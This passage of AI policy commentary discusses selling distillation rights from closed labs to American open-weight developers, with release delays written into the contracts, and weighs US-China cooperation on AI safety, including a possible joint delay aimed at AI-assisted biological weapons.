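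Hedlin proposes that closed labs sell American open developers the right to distill their models by training on the models' answers. This could narrow the gap between American and Chinese open models. It would also shorten the open-weight lag if the American developers published without waiting, so the contracts could require a minimum wait before release.

Trying to slow China's AI developers may make its government less willing to agree to a joint delay. Amodei wants both continued export controls and international coordination on safety. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons is possible because China would benefit too. These weapons may be the best subject for a first joint delay, because biological defences can take years to develop and no plausible limit on chips would hold back every rival for that long.
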